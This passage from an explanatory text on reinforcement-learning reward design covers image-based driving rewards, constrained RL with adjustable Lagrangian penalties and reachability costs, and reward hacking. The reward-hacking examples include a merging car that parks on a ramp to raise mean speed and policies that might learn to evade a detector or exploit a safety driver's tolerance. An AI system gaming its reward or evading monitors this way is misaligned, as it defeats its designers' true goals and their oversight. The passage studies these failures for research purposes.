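| Clear road | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The highest available reward is the same in both scenes. The image score gives the car a reason to slow down near a pedestrian, but the car loses no reward by getting into that situation. Standing still also earns a good part of the reward, as it did at red lights under Roach's formula.

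The simulator stores each step with a blank reward, which a separate process fills in later, so the simulator can keep running without waiting for the slow model. After training, the policy network alone sets the steering and throttle from an overhead map, the car's own state and the next stretch of route, without the detector, CLIP or Qwen3-VL. So far it has driven only in CARLA, where the map comes from the simulator's exact state, as it did for Roach.

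With the penalty, this policy completed 57% of its test trips, compared with 40% for VLM-RL, an earlier system by the same group that uses only fixed sentences. It collided more often than VLM-RL, 0.20 times per trip against 0.10, but at an average speed of 1.8 km/h rather than 10.1 km/h. This fits a reward that teaches the car to slow down near danger rather than stay away from it. In four unfamiliar towns, it still had the gentlest collisions but completed only about 6% of trips, fewer than either of the other two systems tested there.

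### Training with the penalty set to zero

Huang and colleagues then removed the collision penalty and retrained their own system, VLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO, each with three random seeds. ChatScene-PPO has a hand-written reward for smooth driving and no image score. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, which they call an extreme collision, subtracted nothing from the reward and did not end the episode. Hitting a vehicle also subtracted nothing but ended the episode, which is itself a deterrent, as it was for CaRL.

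| Result in training | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a vehicle collision | 81% | 17% | 23% |
| Episodes with an extreme collision | 33% | 34% | 27% |
| Extreme collisions over all of training | 556 ± 11 | 608 ± 35 | 476 ± 176 |
| Routes completed per episode | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Distance per episode | 1,390 m | 1,024 m | 865 m |

DriveVLM-RL had the fewest extreme collisions, but both other methods matched or beat it on navigation. VLM-RL was the best at avoiding vehicles but the worst at avoiding people, which one might expect because the sentences in its reward mention only cars.

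DriveVLM-RL's lead is uncertain because the number of extreme collisions varied so much between its three runs that having 80 fewer than ChatScene-PPO could easily be chance. It also drove less. Dividing the share of episodes with an extreme collision by the distance per episode gives roughly 0.32 per kilometre for DriveVLM-RL, 0.33 for VLM-RL and 0.24 for ChatScene-PPO. This measure is crude because it counts an episode with five such collisions the same as an episode with one, but it removes most of the advantage.

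In tests on ten routes with three seeds, DriveVLM-RL completed 50% of trips, ChatScene-PPO 47% and VLM-RL 40%, so the first two differ by one trip. The clearest difference was again in collision speed, which was 0.7 km/h for DriveVLM-RL and about 4 km/h or more for the others.

Removing the penalty changed little for any of the three. ChatScene-PPO, which had no image score to compensate, did slightly better in tests without the penalty than with it. The penalty may therefore have contributed little, which makes it hard to say that the image score replaced it.

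DriveVLM-RL still hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists nearly 500 times per training run, so a real car could not learn this way without someone to stop it.

### How each signal can fail

A safety driver and a camera can both miss a cyclist in a blind spot, but the driver also feels the car lurch and sees how fast a gap is closing. CLIP only compares one still image with a sentence. For the same reason, models that judge behaviour from images have failed to detect how hard a care robot presses on a person.

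A policy trained to avoid takeovers does best by keeping the driver calm, which isn't quite the same as driving safely. It could follow the car in front a little too closely on every trip, as long as no driver objects. It could also avoid any junction where drivers tend to get nervous. If a driver needs one second to react, the car travels 2.8 m in that time at 10 km/h and 14 m at 50 km/h, so at higher speeds the driver could notice a problem too late to take over.

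A policy trained on images can learn to favour scenes that score well. Huang and colleagues tried the image score as the whole reward, without the factors for speed and lane position. They say the car could then collect reward by staying nearly still in front of a clear road. Its average speed of 14 km/h in tests doesn't really fit that description, but several older image-based rewards did produce cars that hardly moved. With one of them, VLM-RM, the car had no collisions in tests and travelled 3.6 m per trip.

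The driving model trained on Chinese takeovers gives some evidence that a policy can perform worse when it is optimised directly against a learned scoring network. The car passed 81.6% of scenes when Ren and colleagues used their scoring network only to choose better examples for imitation, but 77.3% when they adjusted the car's planner directly to raise its score from the same network. They suspect that the planner moved toward paths unlike those the network had been trained to score, where its scores were less reliable.

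A driver who notices a car exploiting their tolerance can start taking over sooner. CLIP's weights stay fixed during training, so any image it wrongly scores as safe will earn the same reward every time. However, a driver can supervise only one car at a time, while the image models can score steps from a simulator continuously. A real car trained with an image-based reward would need a safety driver anyway, whose takeovers could expose the reward's mistakes. If the driver takes over in a scene that the model has just scored as safe, one of them is wrong, and somebody can check the recording to see which.

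## Emergency swerving with collision risk as a constraint

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable crash rate, and the algorithm looks for the collision penalty that produces it. The designer doesn't set the penalty directly because nobody can tell from its size how often the trained car will crash. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the car collides too often, training raises the fine until risky driving is no longer profitable.

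The agent receives two numbers at each step, a reward and a cost. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If J_r(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit the designer sets. The formal name for such a task is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.) It can have several costs, each with its own limit.

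In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for research on agents that must stay safe while they learn. They point out that, beyond some point, more caution is usually of no real use. A limit expresses this directly, while an ordinary penalty keeps rewarding the agent for further caution.

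### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the reward and the cost in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, because λd is the same for every policy. The difference is that λ changes during training. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the rule:

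new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a learning rate. λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it, but never goes below zero. Bista calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation".

*Lagrangian Methods*, from a similar library called SafePO, has an example with a cost limit of 25, a learning rate of 0.035 and a starting λ of 0.001. If an episode has a cost of 50, the rule above raises λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876. A second such episode raises it to 1.751. If the cost then drops to 20, each update lowers λ by 0.175.

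The policy update uses the advantage for reward minus λ times the advantage for cost, all divided by 1 + λ. The division stops the updates from growing with the penalty. At λ = 0.876, reward has 53% of the weight and cost 47%. At λ = 9, reward has 10% and cost 90%.

The designer still has to tune the starting value and learning rate. OmniSafe warns that a large value for either can leave the agent with little reward, while a small one can let it break the limit.

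### One trip in five

In the two-path example, the short path is worth 5.5 before any penalty and ends in a crash on 5% of attempts, while the long path is worth 2 and never does. Suppose the owner accepts a crash on at most 1% of trips. If the robot takes the short path with probability x, then

J_r = 2 + 3.5x and J_c = 0.05x

The limit allows x to be at most 0.2, so the best policy takes the short path on one trip in five, for an average return of 2.7. With a fixed penalty λ for each crash, the return is 2 + (3.5 − 0.05λ)x, which leads to a different choice:

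| Penalty | Policy with the highest return | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | always the short path | 5% |
| Exactly 70 | every mixture ties | 0 to 5% |
| Above 70 | always the long path | 0% |

No fixed penalty singles out the 20% policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a task where an agent must spend at least one-third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region. No fixed weighting of the three rewards makes the agent learn to do this.

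They also showed that adjusting λ does not always lead to the right policy. Suppose the robot always switches to the best policy for the current λ. When λ is below 70, it takes the short path and its crash rate is 4 percentage points over the limit, so each update raises λ by 0.04η. When λ is above 70, it takes the long path, and each update lowers λ by 0.01η. It takes four decreases to undo one increase, so the robot uses the short path a fifth of the time. Its crash rate averaged over training is the permitted 1%, but the final policy either always takes the short path or always takes the long path.

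Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make λ an input to the policy, much as Gigaflow's drivers receive their reward weights, and keep updating it after training. They prove that the long-run average then meets the limit and that the reward is close to the best possible. For the robot, λ would fall during a run of safe trips until the short path became attractive again.

An owner may not want that, because over 10,000 trips the 20% policy crashes about 100 times, and the robot could have avoided all of those crashes by giving up an average of 0.7 points per trip. An agent that maximises reward will take as much risk as the limit allows if that increases its reward, so an owner who wants no avoidable crashes has to set the limit to zero.

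### Why the penalty overshoots

A neural network changes gradually, which causes another problem. Suppose the robot takes the short path 20% of the time and λ is 60. The penalty is too low, so training makes the short path more common. Crashes exceed the limit and λ starts to rise, but the robot keeps taking the short path more often until λ passes 70. By the time the short path's share is back to 20%, λ is around 80, so the share keeps falling. λ then drops too far, and the cycle repeats. In this simplified picture, the robot is over the limit half the time.

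Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw this pattern when training a simulated four-legged robot. λ was a quarter of a cycle out of step with the cost. The ordinary rule responds only to the accumulated excess, which engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues added one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising. The three terms make a PID controller, which is standard in engineering, and it damped the oscillation in their experiments.

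Oscillation is still a problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that also estimates disturbances and corrects for them. It reports less oscillation, though so far only in simulation.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues also built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. A simple sliding robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The obstacles include forbidden zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects, and their layout changes every episode. The experiments set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, on average.

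They tested PPO and TRPO, an older, related algorithm, first without cost information and then with an adjustable λ. The fifth algorithm was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates its penalty from scratch at every update. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that CPO should in theory stay close to the limit throughout training, though it needs more computation. The table gives averages over 18 tasks with three random seeds each, where plain PPO scores 1.

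| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with λ | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with λ | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The adjustable penalty eliminated nearly all of the excess cost but also most of the return. CPO achieved a higher return but often exceeded the cost limit, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. This result contradicted the 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues that introduced CPO. On the Doggo tasks, which were the hardest, plain PPO learned to walk and reach goals, but with λ added its return was zero.

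A constraint also does not prevent all accidents during training. The two methods with λ still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps in total as plain PPO.

Newer benchmarks show a similar trade-off. *GUARD* (2023) includes tasks in which different robots must reach goals while avoiding eight "ghosts":

| Robot | TRPO: return / cost | TRPO with λ: return / cost | CPO: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
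| Point | 26.0 / 6.8 | 26.3 / 2.1 | 26.5 / 2.6 |
| Walker | 63.2 / 9.9 | 33.3 / 2.5 | 60.1 / 9.2 |
| Arm | 94.7 / 35.7 | 15.5 / 7.5 | 114.9 / 15.2 |

Making the simple point robot safer did not reduce its return. With the other two robots, the adjustable penalty gave the lowest cost of the three methods but also by far the lowest return. With the arm, CPO more than halved the cost and still achieved a higher return than plain TRPO.

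*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) is the successor to Safety Gym. On its harder tasks, *SB-TRPO* (2025) found that no method, including its own, came close to perfect safety. PPO with λ often ended up with poor reward, poor safety or both. These results are for particular simulated robots and depend on tuning, but they give little reason to expect a standard algorithm to meet a limit that the designer sets.

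### What a limit on the average allows

The constraint on average cost does not distinguish between 25 unsafe steps in every episode and 39 episodes with no unsafe steps plus one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe, because the average cost is 25 in both cases.

One alternative is to limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some amount. Another is to limit the average cost over the worst episodes, known as the conditional value at risk. For the worst 5% of episodes, this average is 25 in the first case and 500 in the second. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) includes WCSAC, an algorithm of this kind, in its comparisons. However, the agent needs many episodes to estimate how bad the worst ones are.

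A designer can also set a separate limit for each state, with a neural network supplying the λ for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the oscillation worse. The network may penalise safe states because they are near dangerous ones or, once the policy stops visiting a state, lose a penalty that is still needed there. The paper adds a stabilising term to counter this.

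All of these methods assume that the cost measures the right thing. VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* gives the example of a car that is told to avoid collisions and drives two centimetres from other cars. Safety Gym has a smaller example, as its easier goal-reaching tasks include a fragile vase but assign no cost to breaking it.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that people can help train a cost function just as they can a reward function, and that separating the two has practical advantages. For example, a cost for hitting people still applies when a robot changes jobs, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. This is a good argument for separating them, but someone still has to specify the cost correctly.

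### A car on a slippery road

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a cost that rises once a crash becomes unavoidable, before the crash happens. The car meets a stationary obstacle on a straight road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of packed snow. The policy controls only the steering, while a separate controller tries to hold the speed. The car has to get round the obstacle and return to its lane without spinning or leaving the road.

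A rough calculation shows why a collision flag comes too late. Jiang and colleagues treat the car and the obstacle as rectangles 5 m long and 3 m wide. At 15 m/s on this surface, the car needs about 38 m to stop. To clear the obstacle, it has to move 3 m sideways, which takes at least 1.4 seconds at the limit of the tyres' grip. The car travels about 21 m in that time. If the gap is only 18 m, the car can neither stop nor swerve in time, but a collision flag stays at zero for another 1.2 seconds.

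A violent swerve can miss the obstacle but put the car into a spin, so Jiang and colleagues define a safety measure h that is approximately the larger of two numbers. The first is negative when the rectangles are apart and positive when they overlap. The second is negative while the tyres can keep the car stable and positive when they can't. The car is safe at a given moment if h is zero or negative.

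The reachability value V extends this to the near future:

V(state) = the lowest peak of h that any steering can achieve, given the worst disturbances

The peak is the highest value h reaches over the next few seconds, and the disturbances include factors such as an uneven road surface. The car still has a way to stay safe if V is zero or less, but not if V is positive, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

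Calculating V exactly is impractical for a realistic car, so the researchers trained a neural network on recorded driving. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car, a Changan Deepal SL03. With mirrored and shifted copies, this gave about 4.4 million examples. For each one, training moves the estimate toward

0.01 × h + 0.99 × max(h, V of the next state)

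Suppose h is −1, which is comfortably safe, but V of the next state is +0.5. The target is then −0.01 + 0.495 = 0.485. Positive values, which signal a coming crash, spread backward from the crash one step at a time until they reach a state where another action would have been safe.

This training target leaves out the worst-case disturbance and uses only the next state the drivers' car reached, so the network learns about the disturbances in the recordings and may underestimate rarer ones. It also learns mainly from manoeuvres the drivers tried, and the researchers limited the influence of unusually optimistic estimates.

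The cost at each step is V divided by a constant, clipped to between 0 and 1. The limit on the discounted total is 1. A plain collision flag would make this limit useless, because a crash ends the episode and adds at most 1, so a car that crashed every time would still meet it. The reachability cost instead builds up throughout an approach that can only end in a crash. At ten decisions a second, the last 1.2 seconds could add about 12 before discounting.

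### Results on the slippery road

Jiang and colleagues compared their full method with two variants, running each with ten random seeds. The first variant based the cost on h, the danger at that moment, instead of V. The second kept V but adjusted λ with the ordinary rule instead of a PID controller.

| Cost and λ update | No collision | Reached the target | Highest V | Average steering angle (radians) |
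|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, PID | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 |
| h, PID | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 |
| V, ordinary rule | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 |

No car hit the obstacle with any of the three methods, so the test gives no evidence that the reachability cost prevents more collisions. The reward may explain much of the lack of collisions, because it still contains a fixed collision penalty, along with penalties for leaving the road and for turning too far. The test included neither a version without a cost nor one with a penalty for short times to collision.

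The reachability cost seems to help the car recover after the swerve. To reach the target, the car had to regain control and stay on the road, and with h as the cost it failed in 30% of runs. But the round percentages suggest that each seed had one test run, in which case the difference is only three runs. If the two methods were equally good and three of their 20 runs failed, all three failures would occur with h about one time in ten. The advantage in the highest V is also less impressive than it looks, since two of the three methods trained on V directly.

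The researchers then tested the policy in the real car at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off, and compared it with a conventional planner that predicts the car's motion and follows a calculated path. Both avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy was smoother. Its steering angle peaked at 5.0 degrees instead of 11.3, and the car's rotation peaked at 15.5 degrees per second instead of 32.1. The figures appear to come from a single comparison, so they are evidence that the policy can work on a real slippery surface, but they don't measure how reliably. The researchers left moving obstacles and patches of different grip to future work.

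### Risk to other people in city traffic

On a city street, the cost must also depend on who would get hurt. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a policy in simulated traffic based on recordings from six American cities. The reward includes 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With those terms alone, three arrivals offset five collisions with pedestrians. The car also earns up to 0.7 per tenth-of-a-second step for keeping to its desired speed, so about two seconds at that speed offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

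The separate cost is based on risk, which Li and Okhrin define as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. A prediction model estimates where other vehicles will go. For pedestrians and cyclists, the program uses their recorded movements with random error added. The harm to each party depends on how abruptly the collision would change its speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes about 95% of the change in speed and the car 5%, so the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm.

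The cost adds three quantities with equal weights: the average risk to everyone involved, the average difference in risk between them, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A near miss therefore has a cost even if no collision follows. Li and Okhrin trained the policy with an adjustable λ and tested it on 75 new scenes.

| Training method | Average risk to others | Average risk to the car |
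|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward as a fixed penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Cost with a limit of 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Cost with a limit of 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Cost with a limit of 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The lowest limit reduced the risk to others by 82% and also made the car safer. But the fixed penalty achieved nearly three quarters of that reduction, so most of the benefit came from measuring risk at all rather than from the constraint. Li and Okhrin don't report trying other penalty sizes, and a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

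The constraint also needed two additions to work. Risk was close to zero at most steps, so informative examples were rare. Li and Okhrin made the algorithm replay steps with surprising rewards or costs more often, and gave the network a memory of recent traffic. With a limit of 0.6, the risk to others was 0.165 without the extra replay and 0.213 without the memory, both higher than with the fixed penalty.

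Li and Okhrin give no separate risk figures for pedestrians and cyclists, so the evidence about them comes from individual scenes. In one, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The policy trained on reward alone tried to overtake through a narrow gap, while the constrained policy stayed behind. In another, the constrained policy moved slightly left to give a cyclist more room, then let a merging car go first. These choices are sensible, but the researchers picked the scenes and don't report how often the policy hit anyone across all 75 scenes.

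The cost formula can also favour actions that endanger the car's passengers without helping anyone else. Suppose a cyclist's risk is 0.30 and the car's is 0.02. The average is 0.16 and the difference is 0.28, for a total of 0.44. If the car raises its own risk to 0.20 without helping the cyclist, the average rises to 0.25 but the difference falls to 0.10, so the total drops to 0.35. If the worst possible harm is unchanged, the cost falls although nobody is safer. Li and Okhrin suggest giving more weight to pedestrians and cyclists, but that alone would not remove the incentive to even out the risks by endangering the car's passengers.

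## A merging car rewarded for average traffic speed

The same flawed reward can produce good driving from a small neural network and bad driving from a large one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training networks of many sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards. Researchers already knew of many isolated examples of reward hacking, but hardly anyone had systematically studied when it happens.

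### The car that stays on the ramp

Their best-known example is a merge onto a motorway. Most of the simulated cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. The learned policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars that have to join from a ramp. Its inputs are the position and speed of each autonomous car and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

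The true objective was short commutes without much speeding up and braking. The proxy reward replaced commute time with a seemingly similar measure, the mean speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised the mean speed because nobody on the motorway had to brake for them, but the passengers on the ramp made no progress.

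In this invented example, nine cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. Each has 1 km to go, and the last column gives the position after ten minutes.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each motorway car | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 |
| **Mean speed** | 20 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Trip time of each motorway car | 50 s | 40 s |
| Trip time of the ramp car | 50 s | 600 s so far |
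| **Mean trip time** | 50 s | 96 s |

After an hour, the mean trip time would be 396 seconds. A stopped car can lower the sum of the speeds by at most its own 20 m/s, but its trip time can grow without limit. The nine other cars can offset that 20 m/s by gaining about 2.2 m/s each. With only four cars on the motorway, each would have to gain 5 m/s, and stopping and merging would tie. The loophole therefore depends on there being far more cars on the motorway than on the ramp, as there were in the simulation.

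The merging car scores higher by standing still than by driving well, so a better learner is more likely to stand still. This differs from the case of Roach's cars at green lights, which would have scored higher by driving well.

### Nine rewards with three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws in their proxy rewards into three kinds:

- **Wrong weights.** The reward covers the right things but gives one of them too much or too little weight, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration.
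- **Wrong concept.** The reward measures something else in place of what the designer wants, such as mean speed in place of commute time.
- **Wrong scope.** The reward measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on its motorways, for instance, it may push the congestion onto local streets.

They tested these flaws in four simulated environments. The traffic simulator included the merge and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In a pandemic simulator, with a population modelled on Austin, Texas, the policy could tighten, relax or maintain restrictions each day. It received test results but not the true number of infections. In a medical simulator, the policy decided every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment was Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river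 and shoots at enemies.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | acceleration penalty too small | weights | no |
| Traffic | lane-change penalty too small | weights | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | mean speed replaces commute time | concept | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | health given too little weight | weights | no |
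| Pandemic | political cost left out | concept | yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | smooth movement given too little weight | weights | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | concept | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces cost of treatment | concept | yes, gradually |

For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest, and measured how well each one met the true objective. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of these cases the drop was abrupt, because networks beyond a certain size switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition, after sudden physical changes such as water freezing.

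Rewards with the wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, and rewards based on the wrong concept caused harm in three of four. This difference is weak evidence that wrong concepts are more harmful, since the researchers invented all nine flaws and could have made the weights more wrong.

Besides network size, they varied three other factors that can make an agent more capable, each in a single environment. In Riverraid they trained for longer, using the same smooth-movement reward that the table lists as harmless. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. In the traffic environment they varied how coarsely they rounded the policy's acceleration commands. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic environment they tested more of the population, which gave the policy better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

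The abrupt drops matter most for anyone who tests a reward on a small network before training a large one. A gradual decline would give some warning in the small-scale results. At the merge, the small networks drove acceptably, and their scores gave no sign that larger networks would park the car on the ramp.

### What the larger networks did elsewhere

Whether a policy counts as a failure depends on the true objective that the researchers chose. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Somebody who cared only about health and the economy would call this a success. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because strict rules when few people are visibly ill may cause unrest, and the true reward included that political risk.

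The insulin case is similar. The proxy measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks reduced that risk by using more insulin. The true objective was the patient's expected bill, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger network's extra insulin cost more than it saved. A patient who can afford the insulin might still want that treatment.

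In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true objective was the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints, their scores rose even though they shot less. The proxy looks badly wrong, but it did no harm here because the skill it required also helped with the true objective. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock kept running, which counted as surviving without shooting.

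### Why a good correlation is not enough

A designer might check a proxy by measuring how closely it tracks the true objective in ordinary traffic, but this check can miss failures like the one caused by the parked ramp car. In the invented example, all ten cars might travel at 10 m/s on one ordinary day, 20 m/s on another and 25 m/s on a third, with trips of 100, 50 and 40 seconds. Higher mean speed always goes with a shorter trip in these data, so a mean of 22.5 m/s should correspond to a trip of about 44 seconds. With the ramp car parked, the mean speed is 22.5 m/s, but the mean trip time is 96 seconds.

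The data contain no such case because people almost never park on a ramp. A correlation weights each kind of behaviour by how common it is, so very rare behaviour barely affects it. Training can still settle on that behaviour if it scores highest.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they checked, first when training had barely begun and again when the proxy reward peaked. The correlation was lower after training but usually still clearly positive, even for rewards that had led to hacking. The one exception was mean speed at the merge, where it was negative.

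A simple correlation check might not have caught the worst proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) calculated the correlation for the same kind of merge using a simulated human driving style and found that it was positive. Pan and colleagues had compared whole runs of policies in training, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving. A designer would most naturally have data on human driving, and would have been reassured by it.

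### Trying to detect the switch

Often nobody can measure the true reward while a system is in use, so Pan and colleagues looked for another warning sign. They assumed that the designer has a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not excellent. For the mean-speed reward, the trusted policy was a tiny network with one layer of four units. A detector runs an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to each possible action in the current situation. A large difference suggests that something is wrong.

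One of the researchers labelled 74 trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, leaving out the unclear cases. The table shows how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one, so guessing would get 50%. Both detectors use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One uses the average distance over a run, and the other uses the range.

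| Task | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, mean speed | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

A third detector, which averaged a different measure of distance, matched the first on three tasks and did worse on the other two. None of the detectors worked on every task. Averaging did surprisingly badly on the mean-speed reward, since one would expect a parked car to stand out from a policy that merges.

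The best result for the pandemic, 88.1%, comes from only six problematic and seven acceptable policies, so the detector ranked 37 of 42 pairs correctly. A designer would also have to choose the detector in advance, without labels to show which one suits the task. All of these detectors measure difference from the trusted policy, which is only acceptable, so they could also flag a much better policy. Pan and colleagues add that a policy trained to satisfy the detector may learn to evade it.

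### When two rewards can never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could choose a proxy so well that no such problem is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. Merging and stopping are a pair of this kind for commute time and mean speed. The crash-or-parked test of Knox and colleagues also looks for one, with people's judgment in place of the second formula.

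If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, so improving the proxy return can never lower the true return. Trivial and equivalent rewards both meet this condition easily. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so an agent can't learn from it. An equivalent reward, such as one produced by potential-based shaping, ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, but a designer who could write one would have little need for a proxy. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any useful rewards lie between these two cases, such as a simpler reward that ignores some differences between policies but never reverses their order.

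In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, the two rewards are unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy return cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those are worth more to the owner.

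But a learned policy usually chooses its actions with some randomness, which makes even the better proxy hackable:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic, nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The same thing happens in general because an expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action there. If the policy's probabilities can be changed slightly, so can these weights, in any direction the environment allows.

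The two rewards are like slopes over the same map, where each point is a policy. If one slope rises to the north and the other to the north-east, someone walking west-north-west goes up on the first and down on the second. Such a direction always exists unless both slopes rise in exactly the same direction or one of them is flat.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem that if a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, a policy together with all small variations of it), then two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set must be equivalent. Skalse and colleagues show that restricting the set to policies that already do well under the proxy does not avoid this result.

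Useful proxies can exist, however, for a finite list of policies. The 2026 paper corrects a detail of this second result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them as the true reward does, in the opposite order or equally, and none of these is a useful compromise. Even where the result holds, it gives little reassurance, because training a neural network moves through a practically continuous range of policies.

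The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single conflicting pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training would never come near either policy. By this standard, all nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested are almost certainly hackable, including the four they found harmless. The theorem is a good reason not to look for a perfect proxy, but a designer can't use it to work out which imperfect ones are dangerous.

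Comparing fewer policies can give a more useful guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward is unhackable for just two policies, the one trained on that reward and a reference policy. So the trained policy can't beat the reference on the corrected reward while doing worse on the true one. The guarantee doesn't cover how the trained policy compares with any other policy, but a designer who already has a working system mostly wants to know whether the new one is worse.

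### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues also use a reference, called the base policy. At the merge, it is the model of human driving. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. This requirement excludes rewards that were unsuitable from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy, so a mediocre policy doesn't count as reward hacking if it does at least as well as the base policy.

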